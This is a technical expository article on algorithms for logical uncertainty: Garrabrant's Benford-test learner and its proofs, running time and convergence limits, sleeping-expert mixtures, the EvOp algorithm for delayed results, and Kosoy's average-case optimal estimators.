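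The best X may differ from one Y to the next, as it does in the second row. The search is therefore slightly looser than the plain description, which requires a single class to pass every check.

The learner also works without a separate rule for sentences that L can prove quickly. L is a program that accepts some question numbers, so it can serve as X or Y. The sentences that L accepts within the time limit form a class in which the frequency of provable sentences is exactly 1.

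### A numerical example

Suppose that X is 20 bits long, Y is 10 bits long, and 30.1% of the sentences in their sample are provable. At P = 0.5, |F − P| is 0.199. With 1,000 settled sentences, √Q is 31.6 and √(log log Q), using natural logarithms, is 1.39. The evidence term is then 0.199 × 31.6 / (10 × 1.39), or about 0.45.

The score is the larger of 20 and the evidence term, 0.45, so P = 0.5 scores 20, the same as P = 0.301. An ordinary statistical test would be much stricter. If the true frequency were 0.5, a difference of 0.199 in a sample of 1,000 would be more than 12 standard deviations, and even 50 sentences would normally be enough to cast doubt on 0.5. The difference doesn't affect the learner's score until the evidence term exceeds 20, which takes about 2.7 million settled sentences.

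| Settled sentences Q | Evidence term at P = 0.5 | Values of P that score 20 | Smallest of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 1 million | 12.3 | 0 to 0.625 | 0 |
| 10 million | 37.7 | 0.196 to 0.406 | 0.196 |
| 1 billion | 361 | 0.290 to 0.312 | 0.290 |

The last column matters because the learner breaks ties in favor of the smallest P. Its search starts at 0 and moves to a later P only if that P has a strictly lower score. If this pair of programs alone determined the answer, it would be 0 until about 1.16 million sentences were settled, then rise towards 0.301. While the samples are too small for any evidence term to matter, the learner answers 0 to every question, including whether 2 + 2 = 4.

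The algorithm passes the Benford test however it breaks ties, because Garrabrant's proof covers any P with the lowest score. The tied values therefore all converge to the right probability. In the example, a version that returned the middle of the tied range would already answer 0.301 at 10 million sentences.

The full search applies many checking programs at once and gives more weight to the short ones. If the checking program Y is 5 bits long instead of 10, the evidence term doubles for the same sample, and P = 0.5 reaches a score of 20 after about 655,000 sentences.

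### Running time

The time limit in the Benford test, R(N) = T(N)·N⁴·log T(N), comes from the loops of this algorithm. The outer loop tries N + 1 values of P. The loops over Y and X each go through the programs of fewer than log₂ N bits. There are at most N of these because the code is prefix-free. If each program's code is extended in every possible way to log₂ N bits (rounded down), two different programs never produce the same string, and there are at most N strings of that length. The innermost loop has N rounds, so its body runs at most about N⁴ times in total.

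Each round simulates X, Y and L for at most T(N) steps each. Simulating a machine takes longer than running it, because the simulated machine may have more memory tapes than the simulator. A simple method that keeps everything on one tape can need T² steps to simulate T steps. Hennie and Stearns (1966), in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines*, reduced this to about T·log T with two tapes. Their simulator has a fixed place for the symbols that the simulated machine is reading, and moves the rest of the data past it. It divides the storage on either side into areas that double in size, and usually rearranges only the small areas near the centre. An area of size 2ⁱ needs rearranging at most about once every 2ⁱ steps, so each size takes about T steps in total, and there are about log T sizes.

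Multiplying the N⁴ rounds by T(N)·log T(N) gives R(N). A 20-bit program first takes part when N passes 2²⁰, or about a million. If T(N) = N, the formula gives about 2.5 × 10³¹ steps at that point. In the conference paper, Garrabrant and colleagues say the algorithm "does not have a practically useful run-time" and present it as evidence that a program can have the property.

The algorithm is not optimized and repeats much of its work. The sample for X and Y is the same for every P, but the program recomputes it N + 1 times. It also reruns X on the same question for every Y. Storing these results would cut the number of simulations from about N⁴ to about N². But the number of programs would still double with each extra bit, and the samples would grow no faster, because their size depends on how many sentences L can settle in T(N) steps.

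### Where a sample ends

The learner stops collecting a sample at the first sentence that L cannot settle in time, even if L could settle many later ones. In *Benford Test with Gaps*, Garrabrant explains that stopping there removes a bias. The length of a sentence's shortest proof or disproof may be correlated with its truth value, so the sentences that L has settled may not be typical of their class.

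For example, suppose that 30% of the sentences in a class are true, with no pattern that a fast program could detect. L needs n steps to prove the nth sentence if it is true, and n² steps to disprove it if it is false. With 100 steps for each sentence, L can prove the true sentences among the first 100, about 30 of them, but can disprove the false ones only among the first 10, about 7. So about 30 of the 37 sentences it has settled, or 81%, are true.

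More time makes this worse:

| Steps per sentence | True sentences settled | False sentences settled | Share true among all settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 7 | 81% |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 70 | 97.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 700 | 99.8% |

A learner that counted all the settled sentences would converge to 1 if the true sentences had the shorter proofs, and to 0 if the false ones did, although the right answer is 0.3.

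With the stopping rule, the sample at 10,000 steps contains the first 100 sentences, because L can settle all of those whether they are true or false. If the sentences right after number 100 are true, the sample may also include them, up to the next false one. On average, this adds less than half a sentence, so the frequency is about 30.3%. At a million steps, the sample has about 1,000 sentences and the effect on the frequency is ten times smaller.

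Stopping early is safe because the inequality for irreducible patterns holds at every m, so the frequency stays close to p wherever the sample ends. The definition does not guarantee this for the set of all settled sentences, because a selection program has only T(i) steps to decide whether to accept question i, and in general it cannot determine in that time whether L would settle the sentence within the much longer limit T(N).

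The drawback is that the learner ignores most of L's results. In the example, L has settled about 300,700 sentences after a million steps, and the sample uses about 1,000 of them. One very hard sentence near the start of a class can stop the sample from growing for a long time, and an undecidable one stops it permanently. The evidence term for that X and Y then stops growing too, so even a badly wrong P may keep a low score for that pair.

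The checking programs prevent such a class from deciding the answer when sentence N belongs to an irreducible pattern. L eventually settles every sentence in such a pattern, so when Y is the program that recognises the pattern, X and Y never both accept an undecidable sentence. The sample therefore grows again, whatever else X accepts.

Other algorithms use the same rule. In *The Bayes Score Meliorizer*, a theorem prover spends N steps on each sentence in turn and stops at the first one it can neither prove nor disprove. Garrabrant wrote in *Benford Test with Gaps* that all the methods he then knew for passing the Benford test depended on this rule, though it seemed to keep them from giving coherent probabilities.

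## Why the algorithm passes, and how long it would take

On any irreducible pattern, the right probability keeps a bounded score in the learner's search, while every wrong probability eventually scores higher. Garrabrant and colleagues prove these two claims as separate lemmas and then combine them. Both proofs use Z, the program that recognises the pattern, which exists by the definition of an irreducible pattern. The learner doesn't need to be given Z, because its search covers every short program.

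Below, S is an irreducible pattern with probability p, c is the constant from its definition, and N is the number of a question in S. K(Z) is the length of Z in bits, and C is K(Z) + c. For example, if Z is 20 bits long and c is 5, C is 25.

### The right probability keeps a low score

The learner can only answer with a multiple of 1/N, so let P be p rounded down to such a multiple. If p is log₁₀(2) and N is a million, P is 0.301029. By the lemma, if Z serves as the reference-class program, P scores below C against every checking program Y.

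The score is the larger of K(Z) and the evidence term, and K(Z) is below C by definition. The sample behind the evidence term consists of the first Q members of S that Y accepts. Y therefore acts as a selection program on S, and the definition of an irreducible pattern limits how far the frequency F can be from p:

|F − p| < c · K(Y) · √(log log Q) / √Q

If P were exactly p, the evidence term would therefore be below c. Rounding changes P by at most 1/N, which is no more than 1/Q because the sample has at most N sentences. This adds less than 1 to the evidence term, and K(Z) is at least 1, so the total stays below K(Z) + c.

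The definition covers only samples of three or more. For smaller samples the evidence term is at most √2, so the argument still works if c is at least 2, and a smaller c can be raised to 2 without invalidating the argument.

Both published versions of the proof have a misprint here, giving the score of P as "> C" for all Y. The sign should be "<", since the evidence term is less than C in the line above and the largest score over all Y is less than C in the line below.

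### Wrong probabilities eventually score higher

In the other lemma, Z is the checking program. If P differs from p by at least some fixed ε, then once N is large enough, every reference-class program X gives P a score of at least C.

This follows immediately for any X of C bits or more, because a class's score is never less than its length. That leaves only the shorter programs, of which there are finitely many. In the example, a prefix-free code has at most 2²⁴ programs shorter than 25 bits, or about 17 million.

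Some of these programs X accept only finitely many members of S. Once N is past the last member that X accepts, X rejects N and the learner no longer considers X. Every other X accepts infinitely many members of S. L eventually settles each of those members, so the sample for X and Z grows without limit. X is now the selection program, so F approaches p while P stays at least ε away. The evidence term then grows roughly like √Q until it passes C. There are only finitely many such X, so one value of N is large enough for all of them.

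The inequalities also show how large the samples have to be. Every remaining X scores at least C once

√Q / √(log log Q) ≥ C² / ε.

With C = 25, ruling out every P that is wrong by 0.1 or more takes about 114 million settled sentences in each sample, and ruling out errors of 0.01 takes about 12 billion. The constant has an even larger effect, since doubling C multiplies the requirement by about 16. In the earlier example, a pattern that begins with a million true sentences added about 430 to c, which raises the requirement for errors of 0.1 to about 15 trillion settled sentences.

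In this lemma, Garrabrant and colleagues state the limit on |F − p| using the length of Z, although the definition requires the length of X. The proof still works because X is shorter than C bits, so a larger constant makes up for the difference.

### The theorem

The learner answers with the P whose worst score over all the checking programs is lowest.

For the P just below p, the learner can use Z as the reference class and get a score below C whatever Y is, so the worst score of this P is below C. The worst score of the learner's answer is no higher, so it is also below C.

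Z is one of the checking programs and the answer's worst score is below C, so some X must score below C when Z does the checking. For large N, this is possible only if the answer is within ε of p. The same holds for every ε > 0, so the learner's answers on S converge to p.

The argument requires that the learner tries Z, which it does from about N = 2²⁰ if Z is 20 bits long. It also assumes that the learner ignores checking programs that do not accept N. The formula for the learner's answer includes this condition, but the published pseudocode does not.

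The theorem holds for irreducible patterns. It applies to the original Benford test only if the Benford sentences are an irreducible pattern with probability log₁₀(2), which is conjectured but not proved.

The learner's program doesn't contain the number 0.301, so its answers could still be right if the conjecture were false. If the Benford sentences were an irreducible pattern with probability 0.4, the learner would converge to 0.4. It would fail the Benford test as written, but 0.4 would be the right answer.

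### Why nobody can say when it converges

The theorem gives no question number after which the answers are good, partly because c can be arbitrarily large and partly because some short programs accept only finitely many members of S. Such a program can mislead the learner until the learner has passed the last number the program accepts, and no general method can determine which number that is.

For example, suppose that a misleading start to the pattern has pushed the lowest worst score up to 40, and that a 35-bit program X accepts only one question number, far along in the pattern. When the learner reaches that question, X's class contains only the sentence itself, which L cannot yet settle. The sample is empty, the evidence term is 0, and every P gets a score of at most 35. Unless a shorter class favors a particular value, all values of P tie and the learner answers 0, regardless of its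 answers to neighboring questions. These lapses eventually stop, because only finitely many programs are short enough to cause them.

No program can compute a general bound on how long the learner takes to converge. When the learner is run on the repeated double negations of a sentence, its answers converge to 1 if the sentence is provable and to 0 if it is disprovable. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence, how many double negations it takes before the answers stay within ⅓ of their limit. A second program, D, could then add that many double negations to a sentence, run the learner on the result, and report "provable" if the answer is above ½ and "disprovable" otherwise. D would be right about every provable or disprovable sentence.

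Let G be a program that runs D on the sentence "G outputs 1". If D reports "provable", G outputs 0, and if D reports "disprovable", G outputs 1. Since G stops, a record of its run proves or disproves the sentence, and in both cases D's report is wrong. So D cannot exist, and neither can the program that calculates the bound.

The argument applies to every predictor that passes the generalized test, so a better algorithm would not avoid the problem. *Logical Induction* (2016) reaches the same conclusion about logical inductors, a later kind of predictor.

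### The number of settled Benford sentences

One can sometimes estimate the wait for a single pattern. On the Benford sentences, the learner's evidence is the first digits that L has settled, so the estimate depends on how many L has settled by question N.

Suppose no proof about a first digit is much shorter than the direct calculation. This is a somewhat stronger assumption than irreducibility, which only prevents fast programs from predicting a sentence at its own question number and doesn't constrain how long L takes to settle it later.

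The third sentence, about 3↑↑↑3, then comes within reach at very different points, depending on the time limit:

| Time limit T(N) | Third sentence within reach at N of about | Fourth sentence within reach at N of about |
|---|---|---|
| N | a tower of 7.6 trillion threes | a tower of more than 3↑↑↑3 threes |
| 3↑↑N | 7.6 trillion | far more than 3↑↑↑3 |
| 3↑↑↑N | 3 | 3↑↑↑3 |

A more generous limit lets L settle a particular sentence far earlier, but in the long run it hardly changes the number of sentences settled. Suppose the limit is at most 3↑ᵏN, N is smaller than 3↑ⁿ3, and n is greater than k. Then T(N) is smaller than 3↑ⁿ⁻¹(3↑ⁿ3), which equals 3↑ⁿ4. The next number in the test, 3↑ⁿ⁺¹3, equals 3↑ⁿ(3↑ⁿ3), which is 3↑ⁿ4 with the 4 replaced by 3↑ⁿ3. Computing its first digit takes fewer steps than the size of the number, but the number of steps is still a tower of exponents only a few threes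 shorter. So L cannot have settled sentence n + 1, and the number of settled Benford sentences is at most n.

For large N, the count is therefore at most one more than the largest n for which 3↑ⁿ3 ≤ N, whatever k is. This bound is essentially the inverse of the Ackermann function. According to *The Inverse of Ackermann Function is Computable in Linear Time* (Sureson, 2021), Wilhelm Ackermann proposed his function in 1926 as a simple example of a computable function that is not primitive recursive. A function is primitive recursive if a program can compute it using only loops whose length is fixed before each loop starts. These functions include 3↑ᵏN for every fixed k, but Ackermann's function and 3↑ⁿ3 grow faster than all of them.

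The inverse grows correspondingly slowly. In the most common version, it stays below 5 until N exceeds a tower of seven 2s, which is far larger than any practical quantity. The inverse is easy to compute, as Sureson's title indicates, so a program can quickly estimate how many Benford sentences L has settled, even though it cannot find the next first digit.

In practice the count is two, and neither number begins with a 1. Two independent sentences that each have probability 0.301 would both be false 49% of the time, so the observed frequency of 0 is very weak evidence.

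The same happens with the digits of π in an example of Garrabrant's, quoted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). The machine has 2ⁿ steps to give the probability that digit n↑↑↑↑n of π is a 5. The first two of these positions are 1 and 4, and the third is 3↑↑↑↑3. Counting from the decimal point, the first digit of π is a 1 and the fourth is a 5, so the observed frequency of 5s is one half, but the right answer is one tenth.

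Two sentences are far too few for the learner. In the earlier example with a 20-bit class and a 10-bit checking program, the learner's answer stayed at 0 until L had settled about 1.16 million sentences. To settle that many Benford sentences, N would have to be roughly 3↑ⁿ3 with n = 1.16 million.

The wait would be very long even for a sequence whose answers arrived vastly sooner than those to the Benford sentences. *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), commissioned by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, includes a review of a later MIRI paper on delayed answers. The reviewer considers a case in which the answer to question n arrives after a delay of about eⁿ steps, so that only about log T of the answers are available at step T. At that rate, a million answers would take e^1,000,000 steps, a number with more than 434,000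 digits.

In the conference paper, Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the algorithm is impractical but consider passing the generalized test a fairly powerful property, because a program that passes can detect many kinds of pattern in mathematics. Open Philanthropy's reviewer, commenting on the later paper, was less impressed by guarantees of this type and called asymptotics "easy". The proof for the Benford learner shows that a single program can find the frequency of every irreducible pattern, but it gives no reason to trust the program's answer to any particular question.

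### Learning from ordinary powers of 3

A person who answers 0.301 for 3↑↑↑3 treats it as another power of 3, without waiting for the first digits of a million towers. The learner cannot estimate the towers' first digits from their frequency among ordinary powers, although this would be a natural approach and L can settle the first digits of as many ordinary powers as anyone could want. Garrabrant and colleagues do not discuss the possibility, but their definitions rule it out.

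The most immediate obstacle is the stopping rule, which ends the learner's sample at the first sentence L cannot settle. An example is the class of all sentences "the first digit of x is a 1" where x is a power of 3, written either as 3ᵏ or as 3↑ⁿ3. The list of all sentences starts with the shortest, so the sentence about 3↑³3 appears early, among those about small ordinary powers, and L cannot settle it. If it comes after the first 99 ordinary powers, the sample has about 100 sentences and cannot grow until L settles it. With a 10-bit checking program, the evidence term for P = 0.5 is then about 0.16. The class itself is probably at least 20 bits long, so the evidence term has no effect on the score.

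A class can avoid the early stop by leaving out the smaller towers, for example by containing only the ordinary powers and towers with at least a billion arrows. The sentence about the first of these towers is longer, so it might come after about a billion ordinary powers. Once L has had time to settle those powers, the sample is large and the frequency of leading 1s in it is 30.1%.

The checking programs defeat this class because they have enough time to compute the first digits of ordinary powers. One program can accept every tower but only the ordinary powers that begin with a 1. Its sample then contains only true sentences, so F is 1. Another can accept every tower but only the ordinary powers that begin with some other digit, so F is 0. No P is close to both 0 and 1. If each program is 60 bits long, then for any P, at least one of the two gives it a score above 100 on this class.

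The learner is left with classes that contain few ordinary powers, such as the Benford sentences alone. That class has only two settled sentences, and the evidence term for a sample of two is at most √2. If the program that recognises the class is 20 bits long, every P from 0 to 1 can therefore achieve a score of 20. The answer 0.301 has no advantage over 0.9 unless some shorter program picks out a class that favors 0.301. Otherwise all values of P tie, and the learner answers 0. The guarantee that it converges to 0.301 depends on the settled first digits of the towers.

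The human argument works because it ignores the fact that a computer can quickly find the first digits of ordinary powers. To someone without time to compute them, those digits look like flips of a 0.301 coin, as the towers' first digits do to everyone. A learner could imitate this by practicing on easy questions with too little time to compute the answers. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, suggest something similar for computations in general. A learner would observe the results of many small computations and practice predicting medium-sized ones, whose results can be checked, then use the medium-sized results to predict large ones. In their example, a learner predicts the final position of a ball in a large simulated environment after observing many small ones. They describe this only as an intuitive solution, and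 the algorithm they go on to analyse is also slow. They write that calling its convergence bounds weak "is an understatement".

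## Expert mixtures and polynomial-time predictors

By November 2015 Garrabrant had a much cleaner algorithm that passes the Benford test. As he recounts in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, it combines the probabilities of many programs, each of which may decline to answer some questions. The idea comes from online learning, which studies predictors that answer questions one at a time and learn from the results. Such a predictor often relies on simpler prediction rules, called experts. In 1997 Yoav Freund, Schapire, Singer and Warmuth showed how to adapt the standard algorithms to experts that abstain. An expert is called awake on the questions it answers and asleep on the rest.

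SIA failed because it scored each program on all its answers together. An expert that can sleep specialises in one kind of question, and its score depends only on its answers to those questions.

### Experts that may abstain

Garrabrant's forum post *Subsequence Induction (draft)* treats every program as an expert and gives each a starting weight. We can assume the weights add up to 1. A program is awake on question N if it outputs a rational probability within the time limit. The algorithm answers with the weighted average of the awake programs' probabilities.

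Once the result is known, the algorithm multiplies each awake program's weight by the probability that program assigned to the result, then divides by the probability the average assigned to it. A sleeping program keeps its weight, as if its probability had matched the average.

On the sequence of all 0s, the earlier mixture of two hypotheses gave 0 a probability of only 2/3 at every even place. Suppose instead that one expert predicts 0 with certainty at even places and sleeps at odd ones, a second does the reverse, and a third always answers ½. The two specialists are never awake at the same place, so they don't interfere with each other. If each of the three experts starts with a weight of 1/3, their average gives 0 a probability of 0.75 at the first place, 0.80 at the second and 0.88 at the third, and the probability approaches 1.

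The updates don't change the combined weight of the awake programs, so the total stays at 1 and no single weight can exceed 1. A program that started at 1/1,000 can therefore beat the average by at most a factor of 1,000, measured by the product of the probabilities that each gave to the actual results on the questions the program answered. This holds for every program that meets the time limit, whichever questions it answered.

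Garrabrant notes that this guarantee implies the generalized Benford test for patterns with a rational probability. Suppose a pattern has probability 0.301, and an expert with a starting weight of 1/1,000 answers 0.301 on the pattern and sleeps elsewhere. Each time the algorithm answers 0.4 on the pattern, its score falls by about 2% relative to this expert's on average. After about 330 such answers, the gap would pass a factor of 1,000, which the guarantee doesn't allow. The algorithm can likewise make any other fixed error only a limited number of times, provided that the pattern still looks random to programs with enough time to run the algorithm itself. Although log₁₀(2) is irrational, an expert can output it to N decimal places on question N, which worsens the expert's score by only a bounded factor.

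A commenter on the post compared the algorithm to a prediction market in which programs bet against the market price on the questions they choose. *Logical Induction* later used a market of this kind to build a predictor.

Ordinary Solomonoff induction seems to have only a weak form of this ability. In *sleeping experts in the reflective solomonoff prior*, Chiang and Wyeth compare it with a variant whose programs can consult the mixture's own predictions. They prove that if experts take turns predicting stretches of a sequence, the variant's total penalty is at most the sum of the experts' penalties on their own stretches, plus a term for describing the experts and the switching points.

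### Late results

Garrabrant's mixture needs every earlier result before it answers the next question, a condition he called very restrictive. He sorted the general problem into three levels of difficulty, according to when the results arrive. A program E supplies the true answers, and a predictor that can take about A(n)² steps on question n competes with programs that can take about A(n). A grows so fast that A(n + 1) is much larger than A(n)².

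| Level | When E answers question n | State of the problem, according to Garrabrant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within A(n + 1) steps | Almost completely solved by the mixture above |
| 2 | After some finite time, however long | Much harder, with one valuable property provably out of reach |
| 3 | Possibly never | Unclear until someone solves level 2 |

The program L belongs to level 3 because it never stops on an undecidable sentence. At that level, Garrabrant would judge a predictor only on the questions that E answers. He designed the Benford learner for level 2 and found that it carried over to level 3 very easily, but many other proposals did not.

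Hirahara and Nanashima have since constructed, in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, a predictor for any sequence that an unknown randomized program generates in t steps. It runs in time polynomial in t, under an assumption about computing the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a time limit. But L's answers take far longer to compute than any predictor in the Benford test is allowed to run.

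The guarantee that a mixture keeps up with every expert may fail when results arrive late. In *Concise Open Problem in Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant conjectured that it fails even for two experts, one that always answers 1/3 and one that always answers 2/3. He thought that if results arrived slowly enough, some sequence would make any predictor fall behind one of the two experts without limit. János Kramár disproved this, as Garrabrant reports in *Another Concise Open Problem*.

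The successful predictor works in rounds, each far longer than all earlier rounds combined. It answers slightly more than 1/3, with the excess so small that even the worst results would use only half of the amount by which it may still fall behind the 1/3 expert. If fewer than 40% of the results in a round are 1s, the predictor overtakes the 2/3 expert. If more than 40% are 1s, the predictor gains on the 1/3 expert, and after enough such rounds it overtakes that expert. It then swaps the roles of the two experts. Neither expert's lead can tend to infinity, because the predictor either keeps that lead bounded or eliminates it again and again.

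A follow-up comment showed that the method does not extend to experts whose answers change. Its two experts answer ½ − 1/(n + 3) and ½ + 1/(n + 3) on question n. An adversarial sequence can be arranged in long blocks, so that the predictor must give its answers for a whole block before any of the results are available. The comment sketches a way to choose the results in each block so that at least one expert's lead over the predictor grows without limit.

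### The repeated coin

In January 2016 Garrabrant solved a stronger version of the test that his own algorithm had failed. The solution used a lemma by Jessica Taylor and grew into a paper he and Taylor wrote with Soares on unbounded delays. In it, they replace arithmetic questions with chance events, so that every question has a definite right probability, and show that total scores can be very misleading when results come late.

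In their example, someone tosses a fair coin once, and the forecasters predict it once. They predict a second coin ten times, a third a hundred times, and the kth coin 10^(k−1) times, always before they learn how it landed. The right answer is 0.5 every time. A "gambler" always gives heads a probability of 1. With squared error as the loss, 0.5 costs 0.25 per prediction, while the gambler loses 0 on heads and 1 on tails:

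| Coin | Lands | Predictions so far | Total loss at 0.5 | Total loss of the gambler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tails | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | heads | 11 | 2.75 | 1 |
| 3 | tails | 111 | 27.75 | 101 |
| 4 | tails | 1,111 | 277.75 | 1,101 |
| 5 | heads | 11,111 | 2,777.75 | 1,101 |

Each new coin accounts for about nine tenths of all the predictions so far, so a single head makes up for the gambler's earlier losses. The right forecaster falls behind the gambler whenever the latest coin lands heads, which happens infinitely often.

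No other forecaster can do better against two gamblers, one who always bets on heads and one who always bets on tails. If its average answer for a coin is 0.5 or less and the coin lands heads, it trails the heads gambler by more than a tenth of the largest possible total loss. It trails the tails gambler by as much if its average is 0.5 or more and the coin lands tails. To avoid both, its average would have to be on the correct side of 0.5 for every fair coin. Regret is the gap between a forecaster's total loss and that of the best expert. A standard aim in online learning is an average regret per question that tends to zero, which no forecaster can achieve in this example.

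Giving later predictions less weight solves this problem only in some environments. If prediction n is weighted in proportion to 1/n, every coin carries roughly equal weight and the gamblers lose their advantage. But if the kth coin is instead predicted 10 to the power 10ᵏ times, the last coin dominates again. Garrabrant and colleagues reject choosing a new weighting for each environment as little better than hard-coding the best forecaster.

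The same problem could arise without randomness. In the paper's example, a chaotic subsystem appears many times inside large physics simulations, so an expert that makes an extreme guess about it would be right or wrong in all those places at once.

### EvOp

The gamblers win by making many linked predictions before any result arrives. The paper's algorithm, EvOp (for "eventually optimal"), removes this advantage by comparing two experts only on questions that come after the result of their previous comparison.

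EvOp numbers the experts 1, 2, 3 and so on. To compare expert i with expert j for a given whole number m, it finds the first question on which both are awake and their answers differ by more than 1/m. Each time it learns the result, it looks for the next such question. For each of these questions, it subtracts j's loss and a small allowance in i's favor from i's loss. With squared error the allowance is ε/m², where ε is a fixed number below 1. It adds up these amounts and then adds i − j − m. Expert i's score is the largest total over all j and m. EvOp copies the awake expert with the lowest score, much as the Benford learner picks the probability whose worst score is lowest.

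In the coin example, EvOp compares the gambler with the 0.5 forecaster at most once per coin, so repeating a prediction ten thousand times no longer helps the gambler. The gambler's average loss is then 0.5, and the forecaster's is 0.25. With m = 3 and ε = ½, the allowance is 1/18, so the gambler's total against the 0.5 forecaster rises by about 0.19 per comparison on average.

A Bayes-optimal expert makes the best possible prediction, given the results so far, whenever it is awake, and with probability 1 the results of all its predictions eventually arrive. By the theorem, if the collection contains a Bayes-optimal expert, then with probability 1 EvOp's answers converge to that expert's answers on the questions for which it is awake.

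The proof has two halves, like the one for the Benford learner. The first half shows that the optimal expert's score stays bounded. Its loss is lower on average than its rival's in every comparison, and with probability 1 random variation does not push its score above some bound. The second half concerns any expert that differs from the optimal one by more than 1/m infinitely often. That expert's squared error is on average more than 1/m² higher per comparison, which exceeds the allowance, so its score grows without limit. Expert i's score is never below i − 1, so only finitely many experts can stay under any given bound. Eventually, the only ones still under it agree with the optimal expert.

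Garrabrant had tried sparse comparisons before. *Fixing Resource Bounded Solomonoff Induction (draft)* tests programs on a training set so sparse that a program has time to compute every earlier answer in the set. But a program that could recognise questions outside the set could answer them badly without penalty. He therefore chose the set partly at random, and later marked one step of the proof as wrong. EvOp has no fixed training set that an expert could exploit in this way, because it tests two experts wherever they disagree.

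EvOp can take a very long time to learn. Suppose that the result of question n arrives at step 2ⁿ and that two experts always disagree. EvOp can then compare them on questions 1, 3, 9 and 513, but the next comparison comes at question 2⁵¹³ + 1, a number with 155 digits. The paper's general bound, for a finite collection of experts that keep disagreeing, applies the delay function repeatedly in this way, with more repetitions for higher confidence. If some results never arrive, as for L, the bound is infinite.

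EvOp also gives no guarantee when no expert is Bayes-optimal. An expert that is only the best available may never win, and Garrabrant and colleagues left that case for future research.

### Randomness for bounded experts

The theorem about EvOp uses a random process to define the right probabilities. Applying it to arithmetic requires a sense in which a fixed sequence can be random. Garrabrant and colleagues first tried Martin-Löf randomness. Both halves of their proof concern properties that hold with probability 1 and that a program can check, so these properties also hold for every Martin-Löf random sequence.

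This is of little use, as they point out. Let the experts be all programs, and let the sequence be the binary digits of Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. The theorem then holds, but no program can predict those digits better than by always answering ½. The questions of interest have computable answers, and a computable sequence is never Martin-Löf random. The theorem needs randomness relative to a limited class of experts, such as those that run in polynomial time.

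The authors knew of no satisfactory definition of randomness for a class of experts, but they outlined one. A sequence would be random for the class if it had every property that holds with probability 1 and that some expert in the class can check. An expert that kept beating the optimal one would show that the sequence lacks such a property. They called this a strong reason to expect EvOp to succeed on random sequences, but left the definition open.

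Many definitions of randomness with limited resources already existed. *Sub-computable Boundedness Randomness* (2014) refers to twenty-five years of work on the subject. Late results make a definition harder, because a test may use only the results that have already arrived. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) gives a definition that includes this restriction. It uses martingales, which are betting strategies for a fair game. If a strategy has d(w) money after the results w, then d(w) is the average of d(w0) and d(w1), the money it would have after one more 0 or 1. A sequence is random for a given time bound if no such strategy can win unlimited money when it must compute each bet within the bound, using only what has been revealed so far.

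The 2023 paper applies the definition to an agent that repeatedly chooses among options. If one option is always available and its rewards are random in this sense over the rounds when the agent takes it, the agent's long-run average reward is at least ½. This fills part of the gap. But the definition covers only fair coins, so it doesn't directly apply to a pattern with probability 0.301, and the theorem is about rewards, not EvOp's forecasts.

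### Kosoy's average-case version

Vanessa Kosoy avoided the difficulty by making the questions random. In August 2015 she proved a version of the Benford test using average-case complexity, the study of how hard problems are on typical inputs.

Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, introduce the approach with a car's licence plate, 7614829. A friend offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number is composite. You can't factor it in your head, but you can see that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it. About 1 in 16 numbers of this size is prime, and ruling out those divisors raises the probability to a little over a fifth, so betting that it is prime is worthwhile at those odds. The number is 271 × 28,099, so you would lose. The probability makes sense because the plate is one of many that might have driven past.

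In the forum post *predictor schemes with logarithmic advice*, Kosoy's definitions start with a distributional estimation problem. This consists of a function f that gives every bit string a value between 0 and 1, and a probability distribution over bit strings for each size k. For the licence plate, f would be 1 on primes and 0 on other numbers, and the distribution for size k might be uniform over k-bit numbers.

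A predictor scheme is a program that receives the size k, a number j that measures the available resources, and a string x. It also receives advice, a string of extra information that depends on k and j but not on x, and whose length grows only logarithmically. The program may toss coins, and it outputs a guess at f(x) in time polynomial in k and j.

The scheme is optimal if no other scheme has a noticeably lower expected squared error:

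E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(Q − f)²] + δ(k, j) for every rival scheme Q.

The average is over x and the coin tosses, and δ must belong to a chosen family of functions that count as negligible.

A problem f is irreducible with expectation α if no scheme A that outputs only 0 or 1 can select inputs on which f differs noticeably from α on average. In symbols, E[(f − α)·A] must be negligible for every such A. If f is the last bit of a random string, the only possible α is ½. But the scheme that selects strings ending in 1 gives (1 − ½) × ½, or ¼, so the problem is not irreducible.

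Kosoy's theorem is that a problem f is irreducible with expectation α exactly when the constant answer α, rounded so that it can be written down, is an optimal predictor for f. To see that optimality implies irreducibility, suppose some scheme could select a share s of the inputs on which f averages α + d. Answering α + d on those inputs and α elsewhere would lower the expected squared error by sd². If the constant α is optimal, this gain must be negligible.

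For the other direction, the error of a rival Q minus the error of α equals

E[(Q − α)²] − 2E[(Q − α)(f − α)].

Q can do better only if the second term is noticeably large. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, the rule "select x if Q(x) is above t" is a scheme of the kind in the definition, so irreducibility makes its contribution negligible. Averaging these rules over all t gives Q, so the second term is negligible too.

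If two predictors are both optimal, averaging them gives an error lower than the mean of their two errors by a quarter of the mean squared difference between them, so that difference must be negligible. Every optimal predictor for an irreducible problem must therefore be close to α on average, and so passes the Benford test.

### Three changes to the definition

Kosoy also adapted Garrabrant's definition of an irreducible pattern and proved that any pattern that meets her version is irreducible in the average-case sense. Her version allows f to take any value between 0 and 1, whereas Garrabrant's sentences are either provable or not. Her condition must hold for a family of time bounds that differ by a polynomial, whereas he fixed a single T(N). She also allows selection programs to toss coins.

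Her condition for patterns otherwise keeps Garrabrant's formula, including the factor for the length of the selection program. The proof uses this factor because a scheme's advice becomes part of the selection program and lengthens it. The increase is only logarithmic, so the allowed deviation barely grows. There are 2ᵏ strings of length k, and the formula limits a selection program's advantage to about 2^(−k/2), ignoring constants and logarithms. For k = 40 this is about one in a million.

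### An average in place of a sequence

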